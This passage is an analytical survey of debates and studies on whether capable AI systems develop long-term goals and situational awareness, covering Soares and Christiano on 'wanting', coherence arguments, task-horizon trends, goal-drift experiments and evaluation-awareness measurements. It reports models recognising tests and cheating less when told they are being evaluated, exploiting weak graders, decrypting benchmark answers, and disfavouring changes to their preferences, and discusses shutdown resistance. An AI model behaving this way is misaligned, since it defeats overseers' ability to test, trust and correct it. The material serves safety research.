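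Coherent long-term goals combine the last two and make the danger premise plausible. An AI that only pursues assigned goals and steers past obstacles can still do harm, for example if somebody assigns it a bad goal, but a new instruction would normally change what it does. Almost any transformative task requires those two abilities. The ability premise therefore depends on whether an AI that is good enough at completing difficult tasks will also have lasting goals.

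In the 2021 exchange, Ngo defines agency as having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. An AI could have either without the other. Ngo's imagined AI scientist, which loses track of its work when left running for a month, lacks the ability but could still care about the distant future. An AI that can work on one project for a year might care about nothing beyond finishing it.

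### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the ability to do long-horizon tasks comes with something like motivation. He was answering people who said that large language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He replied that the AI of the time was also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that he considered this more or less the same fact as its not wanting much.

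He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, to a limited extent, because it reaches it however its opponent moves.

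The argument has four steps:

1. A long-horizon task involves bringing a large, complicated and partly unobserved world into a particular state.
2. Such a world keeps producing surprises.
3. An AI that takes up a new target after each surprise won't reliably reach the target it started with.
4. So an AI that reliably succeeds keeps returning to the same target, which is what wanting means in the behaviourist sense.

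Soares said that the point seemed almost tautological to him, and it nearly is if it is only a claim about steering past obstacles. Two further claims make it alarming. First, he thinks the AI's target is very unlikely to be exactly the one its programmers intended. He supports this with the same analogy with natural selection that Yudkowsky uses, adding that humans went on to invent birth control. Second, he thinks an AI that excels at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He admitted that he gave even less support for the first claim than for his main argument.

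The claim that an AI with long-term goals would resist shutdown needs its own argument. An AI that can work around bad roads to carry out the malaria plan may or may not also work around people who call it off. A good human manager is persistent too, but stops when an ethics board halts a drug trial.

A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main argument. Investors complain that AI can't run a company by itself, and safety researchers find the same fact reassuring, so progress for the investors is bad news for the researchers. But the reviewer described three possible ways to avoid the danger. The AI might want to finish its task but want even more strongly to act with integrity. Developers might find a way to make it persistent without making it willing to turn on them. Or people might choose not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep humans in the loop. The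 reviewer saw plenty of difficulties with all three.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Soares's argument relied mostly on equivocating between definitions of "want". He accused Soares of defining wanting so that completing a long task implies it, then drawing conclusions that hold only for wants nobody can control. If a system proposes good strategies for achieving X when asked, and the strategies adapt to obstacles, one can say that it wants X, but anyone can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what it wants.

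His test is to ask the same system about something else. For example, an AI might advise a campaign for a dam on Monday and the campaign against it on Tuesday. If its advice is equally good on both days, it is generally good at working out which actions lead to which results. If Tuesday's advice is subtly bad and the dam gets built, the AI wants the dam in a sense that should worry people.

One defender of Soares cited his earlier point that nobody can write out a long plan in advance. Christiano answered that a user can ask again whenever something new happens. Another commenter described how developers might train an AI to work this way. A person reviews each hour of the AI's work on a six-month project and rates how promising it looks for the project as a whole. The AI then probably learns to do what reviewers approve of, but it is much less clear that it would learn to want the final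 result. The commenter conceded that an AI trained this way might also perform worse. However, training on final results takes much more work per data point, since a six-month project at 40 hours a week provides about 1,000 hourly ratings but only one final result.

The same commenter compared such systems to companies, which achieve long-term aims through employees who may care only about this week's assignment. Somebody replied that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. That is true, but it fits Christiano's view fairly well, because a boss can reassign an employee who wants to please them.

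Another reply applied the distinction between model and system, arguing that an agent built around a language model may have worrying wants that the model lacks. As agents get better at removing obstacles and people give them more control to solve harder problems, the whole system might become dangerous even if no neural network in it has goals about the world. The commenter was trying to state Soares's side fairly and thought that strong forces would prevent this outcome. Still, the argument shows that testing the model alone isn't enough. In the dam example, the team would also have to check whether Monday's notes are still in the agent's memory on Tuesday.

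One of Soares's defenders then said that an AI which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still count as wanting things. He proposed first establishing that long-horizon ability goes with wanting, and then arguing about whether people could see and control the wants. Christiano asked why anyone would then need Soares's post, since one could show people AI agents that achieve goals and point out that more competent agents would be scarier if their goals conflicted with ours. The defender said he already gave people almost exactly this short pitch. The disagreement had become much narrower, because he and Christiano mostly agreed about prompted agents and differed over whether "want" should include wants that people can control.

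Disagreement remained over Soares's claim that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction or an extreme surprise. Christiano asked for a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would name something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts when AI had made research ten times faster. A defender offered Soares's old proposal to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the indirect answers that researchers later invented. That tests originality more than wanting. Another commenter predicted that AIs could write novels with foreshadowing without having goals that carry over between situations, and put a 70% probability on AI novels matching typical bookstore novels by December 2025. Someone pointed out that this gave a way to measure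 the novels, but not to settle the dispute over whether the AI would still be as much a tool as before.

The commenter who described the hourly reviews found the agents of 2023 reassuring because humans had designed the parts that made them pursue goals, and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. He conceded that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get more reward for results.

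### Gillen on research and stable aims

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once thought that language models were safe helpers because they had no goals, and that a little extra training wouldn't change this. He later decided he had not considered what superhuman research requires. He argued that to overcome new obstacles, an AI must choose actions based on a model of how they lead to the intended outcome.

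A commenter replied by distinguishing an AI with one fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals capably but whose goal depends on the context. The commenter thought that high capability implies only that an AI can pursue goals, and that having one fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen mostly accepted this but called an AI with context-dependent goals unstable. He argued that a person who runs after ice cream whenever they see it will be worse at everything else, notice this, and try to correct it. Similarly, someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday. He said that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, which give the AI a reason to merge or remove any goals that depend on context. He was unsure how strong this pressure is.

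Both of Gillen's examples involve a person who remembers. The person regrets on Wednesday what they chose on Tuesday because they remember the choice and still have the same bank account. Separate conversations with a language model may share neither memory nor money, so the pressure towards coherent long-term goals is probably weak unless developers add a lasting memory or the AI works on one project for a long time. Automating research probably does require long projects, which supports Gillen's argument. But AI companies also train models to do what the current customer asks, and an assistant that kept working for yesterday's customer would be defective. This training favours aims that depend on context.

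Human goals don't settle the matter either. A commenter on Soares's post observed that some of their own wants, such as staying warm, had been stable since birth, while others came and went without any effort to preserve them, like a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner of the pie business has lasting goals behind it, such as money and status. If AI research agents work this way, the important question is whose lasting goals are behind their projects. They could be the AI's own or those of the person who assigns the projects.

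### Money pumps

Coherence arguments are meant to make Gillen's pressure precise by showing that an agent with inconsistent preferences can give up something and get nothing in return. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. Anyone who notices can repeat the cycle 100 times and collect $300, a form of exploitation philosophers call a money pump.

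An AI avoids this pump if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z. If they are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent, then one can assign each outcome x in a finite list a number U(x) so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the AI prefers x to y. Under some further conditions about risk, the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, so a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 is worth 5. Supporters of the argument conclude that capable AIs will avoid sure losses and so will act as if they were maximising a utility function. They expect such an AI to pursue one consistent set of aims.

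A commenter on Soares's post objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions the AI takes and 0 to every other sequence. This is true even of the AI that pays to go round in circles, which might enjoy swapping. So knowing that an AI maximises a utility function doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we limit what the function can be about. If it must be about money, the money pump does rule out paying 3 to end up where one started. But it is a separate assumption that an AI cares about money, or about the state of the world at all. Another commenter described a calculator as a perfectly coherent agent whose preferences concern only which output goes with which input.

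Completeness is also hard to justify, because an AI can avoid trading its way to a worse outcome without it. An AI might have no preference between a painting and a holiday, and still have none if the painting is scratched, although it prefers the undamaged painting to the scratched one. It could then swap the undamaged painting for the holiday, swap the holiday for the scratched painting, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing to end with anything it likes less.

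Money-pump arguments also don't rule out short-sightedness. An AI that cares only about the quality of its current answer, or only about following the latest instruction, can have complete and transitive preferences. Coherence arguments give some reason to expect aims that don't conflict with one another, but they don't show that an AI will care about distant outcomes or that developers can't choose what it cares about.

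### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, called the 50% time horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. The model might need much less time than that, so the measure doesn't show how many hours the model itself can stay on track.

METR's latest figures, from November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months in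 its original data. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10, which would take models from one-week tasks to ten-week tasks.

The numbers for long tasks are uncertain. In January, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other lengths. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A similar correction now would reduce a 40-hour horizon to 28 hours, or possibly 16.

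The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose almost linearly. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may therefore have been easier to achieve than it looked.

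Time horizons measure one of the four kinds of having goals, the pursuit of assigned goals. They also partly measure steering past obstacles, because a week-long software task usually includes bugs and dead ends. They don't measure what a model would aim for without an assigned task. The growth in horizons fits Soares's argument, which implies that models with longer horizons will be more persistent, but Christiano would expect the same growth in models that take a new goal from each prompt.

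The November update also included open-ended work, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement matters for automating most scientific research, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth doing. Models might do worse here because judgement requires caring about where a field will be in several years. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

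That article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. This weakens the reassurance that Soares's critics took from the agents of 2023, because one critic had said the reassurance would be lost if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. The gains don't show that the resulting agents have lasting aims, and tests for such aims have to measure something other than success at tasks.

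### Systematic and random errors

One such test uses an AI's mistakes, which should consistently point the same way if it is pursuing a wrong goal and scatter if it loses track. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a scattered part (variance), using the formula error = bias² + variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a bias of 3, a variance of 0 and an error of 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance and error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

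Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate on average.

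Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target faster than they learned to keep moving towards it.

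Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is some evidence against the necessity claim, because it suggests that AI can get better at hard tasks without becoming correspondingly more consistent. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.2 and variance falls from 5 to 0.8, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but total error falls from 10 to 1 and the model pursues its target much more reliably.

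Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions. But a system could average many proposed plans before acting, which might make an inconsistent model behave much more consistently.

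Most of these tests measure how reliably a model pursues an assigned goal. A science question gives a model with a hidden aim almost no opportunity to act on it. Hägele and colleagues point out that their tasks had clear and correct targets. They expect that if developers train an AI on the wrong target, the resulting systematic error will dominate as the AI improves, because the other kinds of error shrink towards zero.

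The safety questions come closer to testing for lasting aims. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. An AI with the same aims across contexts should answer such a question fairly consistently, unless it had a reason to hide its view. This is a small piece of evidence, and it concerns a model from 2025.

### Stated preferences

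In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more consistency by asking models to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, had them reply only "A" or "B", and swapped the order to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

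The researchers then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict choices left out of the fitting, the more the model acts as if it had one underlying ranking. The fit was better for larger models.

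Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. Choosing between outcomes at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns are circular. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their own highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

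This is good evidence that models keep the same stated preferences across many comparisons and wordings, which is part of keeping the same aims across contexts, but it is much weaker evidence about what they do. Even in the open questions, which still involved only words, the largest models often named something other than their favourite. The preferences of different companies' models also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably due to shared training text. The rankings might therefore summarise opinions in that text, just as an encyclopaedia might imply a consistent ranking of composers without being written to promote any of them.

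Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value the future by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a sum falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. For example, a chooser who values a sum n months away at 1 / (1 + 0.1n) of its present value would accept $2,200 in a year or $7,000 in five years instead of $1,000 now. A chooser who also wanted $2,200 after one year but discounted at a constant rate would want about $51,500 after five. The researchers take the curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to distant outcomes.

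But hyperbolic discounting makes choices inconsistent over time. With the same curve, $1,500 in six months is worth about $940 today, so the chooser prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are two years further away, the $1,500 is worth about $375 and the $1,000 about $294, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $1,500. Once the two years have passed, it prefers the $1,000 again. The result suggests some care about distant outcomes, but also aims that shift as time passes. The choices involved imaginary money, and the main analysis excludes models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

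The result most relevant to Soares's worry about shutdown is about changes to a model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare those futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes, and reading about a future change is very different from facing an attempt at modification. Even so, an AI with coherent long-term goals would probably give answers like these.

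### Holding on to an assigned goal

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test of goal persistence, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the operator's standing instruction, set the goal of maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders put pressure on the models to reduce emissions instead. Drift is the fraction of invested money held in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so a model with 80% of its portfolio in profitable stocks and 20% in green ones has a drift of 0.2.

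GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while all the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a portfolio and message history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many of them continued the drift. Some recognised the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the experiments. A long record of another model's behaviour could pull a model away from an explicit instruction, which suggests that the goal depended more on the text of the conversation than on any lasting aim of the model.

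Another of their experiments is close to Christiano's test. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the system prompt to demand low emissions and ran it for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately and reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually did. The successful switches support Christiano's view, since an AI that swaps its goal for the opposite one on request doesn't want either goal in the worrying sense. The models that failed either missed the edit or followed their own earlier behaviour, which is a different problem from having a hidden aim. The experiment gives no evidence that the old goal would carry over into a new conversation.

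Menon and colleagues measure how well models pursue an assigned goal under pressure within one long context. They don't test whether models care about distant outcomes, or whether an aim carries over from one task to an unrelated one. They also warn that agents that never drift pose their own dangers. Models' inability to hold goals over long periods currently limits how much harm a deceptive model could do, and an agent that kept its goals might also be harder to correct.

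*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that proposed measures of goal persistence and drift are still at an early stage and lack a common standard. It also notes that evaluators struggle to tell drift from sensible adaptation. A command agent that correctly changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may look much the same as one that has misread its orders.

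Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that gives a low score to a system that can restate its goal but is easily redirected. A system that keeps its goals within one context scores higher, and one with robust policies that persist across contexts scores highest. This scoring makes sense for customers, who don't want a hidden instruction in an email to take over their assistant. But Christiano's reply to Soares relies on people being able to redirect an AI easily. An AI could meet both needs by resisting strangers and obeying the person in charge, but a score that counts only how firmly it holds its goal can't show whether it does.

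## Situational awareness

An assistant that obeys the person in charge and resists strangers has to know who that person is and which words are theirs. Customers want an AI to have this kind of knowledge, but it becomes worrying when it extends to how developers train and test the system, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, took the term "situational awareness" from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He uses it for the skill of working out which pieces of abstract knowledge apply to one's own circumstances, and then applying them. It has four parts:

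- Knowing facts about AI systems, for example that training reinforces behaviour that earns reward.
- Knowing that one is such a system, so that those facts apply to oneself.
- Recognising a test, or telling an evaluation from real use by its details.
- Using this knowledge when choosing actions.

A shop assistant may know that companies send mystery shoppers to check on staff, know that her own employer does so, and notice that today's customer asks oddly thorough questions. She can still serve him as she serves everyone else. AI systems can also have some parts of situational awareness without the others. Ngo described a task in which reviewers score answers, and asked GPT-3 when it should say people first landed on the Moon if the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 chose the answer that nobody had ever landed there. Choosing that answer takes some knowledge of how scoring works,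 but GPT-3 didn't have to realise that people had trained it in a similar way.

### Self-awareness and strategic awareness

Ngo had earlier used the term "self-awareness". In 2020 he meant that a system understands itself as part of the world, and in the 2021 exchange he meant that it knows it is an AI in training. He later avoided the term because it suggests introspection or consciousness, and he meant neither.

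Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" is broader because it covers how power works in the human world. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether a system could predict the results of resisting its own shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use the same understanding in its plans. He thinks self-driving cars fail this test. But they track their own position and predict how other drivers will react to them, so they have a little of what Ngo called self-awareness in 2020.

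An AI can also have strategic awareness without being able to recognise tests. It might understand governments, electricity supply and its own off switch very well and still mistake a staged emergency for a real one.

### Whether science requires it

In the 2021 exchange, Ngo thought it plausible that people could build an AI that solves scientific problems with very little self-awareness. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether science requires an AI to model itself and, separately, whether training would happen to produce self-modelling anyway.

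Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed whether science requires situational awareness. Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist has to infer the causes of its sensory experience. Ngo answered that video and audio from a body one is piloting are very different from a file of results from a particle collider. The difference matters because an AI that reads the file can explain everything in it without mentioning itself, while an AI that runs its own experiments can't always do that. If its robot arm keeps contaminating the samples, for example, the correct explanation of the data includes the arm and whatever controls it. Even then, the AI needs to know only that it controls the arm, not how people trained it.

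Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about whether training would produce self-modelling by accident. Yudkowsky thought it easily could, especially if self-modelling was even slightly useful for the problems that developers set. Ngo had a fairly strong prior the other way. He said that self-modelling is built very deeply into almost every organism, and he expected it to be very hard for an AI to develop without significant optimisation pressure towards it.

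A year later, Ngo described that pressure himself. He now expected AIs to develop situational awareness because it helps them earn reward on many tasks. An AI planning a new task should include only steps it can carry out, so it needs to know its own abilities. An AI judging whether its answer is right does better if it knows how machine learning systems commonly fail. He added that whatever lets an AI see that such facts are relevant will probably also let it see the relevance of its upcoming reward and its developers' tests. This is consistent with his 2021 position, which was about training without such pressure, but it leaves much less hope of avoiding situational awareness in practice. Carlsmith identified internet text as another source of this knowledge. The text discusses AI at length, so training on large amounts of it is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation.

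Later evidence mostly favours Yudkowsky on this question. In one training run intended to reduce scheming, researchers removed the examples in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated, but that awareness still rose during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* treats this as a sign that developers who use reinforcement learning on modern models should expect evaluation awareness by default. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, cites two recent cases of models applying facts about training to themselves. GLM-5.3 reasoned without prompting about how its actions could change its future behaviour through training, and Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens some behaviours over others.

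None of this shows what would happen to an AI trained only on physics data. Ngo may still be right about such an AI, but companies are not building their leading models that way.

### Asking models whether a conversation is a test

Researchers have measured models' ability to recognise tests more than any other part of situational awareness. The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 divided situational awareness into seven components, one of which tested whether models could tell evaluation from deployment in short pieces of text. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this component alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The most thorough measurement so far is *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026).

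The dataset has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as public chat logs and coding sessions. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about it, for example whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to a grader. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation, so four out of five gives 0.8. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

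The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

The test has some weaknesses. Models partly judge style. Every model thought conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use, and differences in which model wrote the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in their scores, when they should have explained none. Answers also depend on what the question asks about. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the interaction as an evaluation when asked about its motivation, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. It seems to have regarded these as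 practical tasks that had been put into a test, as many benchmark tasks are.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. That holds only if models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. The results are also weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a careful human or a classifier without self-knowledge could sort the same transcripts.

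### Noticing without being asked

Developers read the reasoning that models write before answering to see whether they recognize, unprompted, that they are being tested. In an early case, Claude 3 Opus guessed during a retrieval task that somebody had inserted an odd passage as a joke or to test its attention. According to Li and colleagues, such remarks quickly became common. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

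A model's written remarks about being tested can miss much of its awareness. Models that don't reason before answering make such remarks less than 1% of the time, yet they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. Anthropic therefore also uses interpretability tools, which read a network's internal states. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that these tools detected the model's unstated awareness that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model's written remarks were about 30% more common than those of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and different phrasing.

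Later system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, continue the trend. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, and that the model did not always put these into words.

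### Acting on the knowledge

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a stricter measure, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes on the forum LessWrong. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview counted transcripts in which the model merely considered the possibility, so it isn't comparable.)

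These percentages show that the knowledge affects choices, but not whether the choices were better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Researchers have shown in other models that the effect is causal, by strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to test awareness and observing changes in safety-relevant behaviour.

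A simpler experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test, which shows what it does with that knowledge regardless of whether it can recognise a test itself. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

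This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but other observations in the same post are consistent with the result. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other tempting environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The author's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in avoiding traps it can identify as traps.

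### Which tasks need it

An AI that automates machine learning research must know a great deal about AI systems. For example, it can't fix a training run that teaches models to fool their graders unless it understands how that happens. It doesn't strictly need to know that it is an AI itself, since human researchers do the same work without being AIs. But an AI that knows language models invent citations only has to learn that it is a language model to start checking its own citations, which its developers would want it to do.

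Such an assistant would also need to be good at recognising tests, because part of its job is building them. To write an evaluation that other models will take for real use, an AI has to notice whatever would give the evaluation away. Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars fits well here, because I can't think of a way for an AI to be good at removing those clues from another model's test and bad at seeing them in the tests it is given.

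An AI that designs proteins needs none of the four parts of situational awareness. It has to find a sequence of amino acids that will bind to a target, and knowing about companies, graders or its own training doesn't help with that. Carlsmith lists classifying proteins and translating languages among the tasks that don't seem to require strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he had seen in 2021. He also warns that people have often been wrong when they argued that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. The ability premise for situational awareness therefore holds for automating AI research but probably fails for a narrow transformative task in biology or materials.

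The forecast version is more convincing. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model, which is also the one with the 43% score, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An AI doesn't need to know how its developers test it to solve physics problems. This model has both abilities because the company trains one model for every kind of work, a commercial practice that looks likely to last. Cam thinks developers could partly separate the two abilities by filtering details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods out of the text a model learns from, though he says the case for this still relies heavily on intuition. Filtering would be least practical for an AI research assistant, which needs those details for its job.

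### Knowledge without a motive

A system with situational awareness knows what its options are, but that knowledge does not give it a reason to prefer any of them. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognised a web research benchmark, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and decrypted its answers (*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, 2026). This behaviour does not require any aim beyond the one the task supplied, which was to find the answer.

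Li and colleagues point out that the same knowledge can also lead a model to behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that developers should aim for this consistency directly, because keeping models unaware of tests is unlikely to work as the models improve.

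If a system has a bad motive, situational awareness makes that motive much harder to find and correct. An unaware system with a harmful aim acts on it during training, where people can see and penalise the behaviour. Ngo argues that an aware system with long-term goals has a reason to earn high reward whatever those goals are, so training no longer removes them.

Suppose a model recognises a share h of tests and mistakes a share f of real situations for tests. Suppose also that it misbehaves at rate r when it believes a situation is real and at rate t when it believes it is in a test. Its rate of misbehaviour in real use then exceeds its rate in tests by (h − f) × (r − t). This gap is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use (h = f). It is also zero if the model behaves the same whichever it believes it is in (r = t), however good it is at spotting tests.

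Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests (h) and mistakes 20% of real cases for tests (f), which is roughly what an AUROC just under 0.9 allows. Suppose it also misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real (r) and 1% when it thinks it is a test (t). Evaluators would see misbehaviour in 2.8% of tests, while users would see it in 8.2% of real cases. For Fable 5.2 on peralice's task, the announcement alone made a difference of 27 percentage points. The value of r − t there may be larger, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the announcement.

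## Planning against overseers

A model that behaves better when it detects signs that it is being tested may have learned different habits for tests and for real use. Or it may behave well in tests because doing so keeps its supervisors from changing it, in which case it is planning against them. Agency in this sense depends on why the model acts as well as on the effect of its actions.

A builder who plasters over a faulty cable the day before an inspection has planned against an overseer if he did it so that the inspector wouldn't see the cable, even if all he wanted was to finish the job and go home. If he did it then because the plasterer was free, he may mislead the inspector without having planned to. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether he would have done the same if he knew the inspector would find the cable anyway.

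For an AI, this leaves three separate things to look for:

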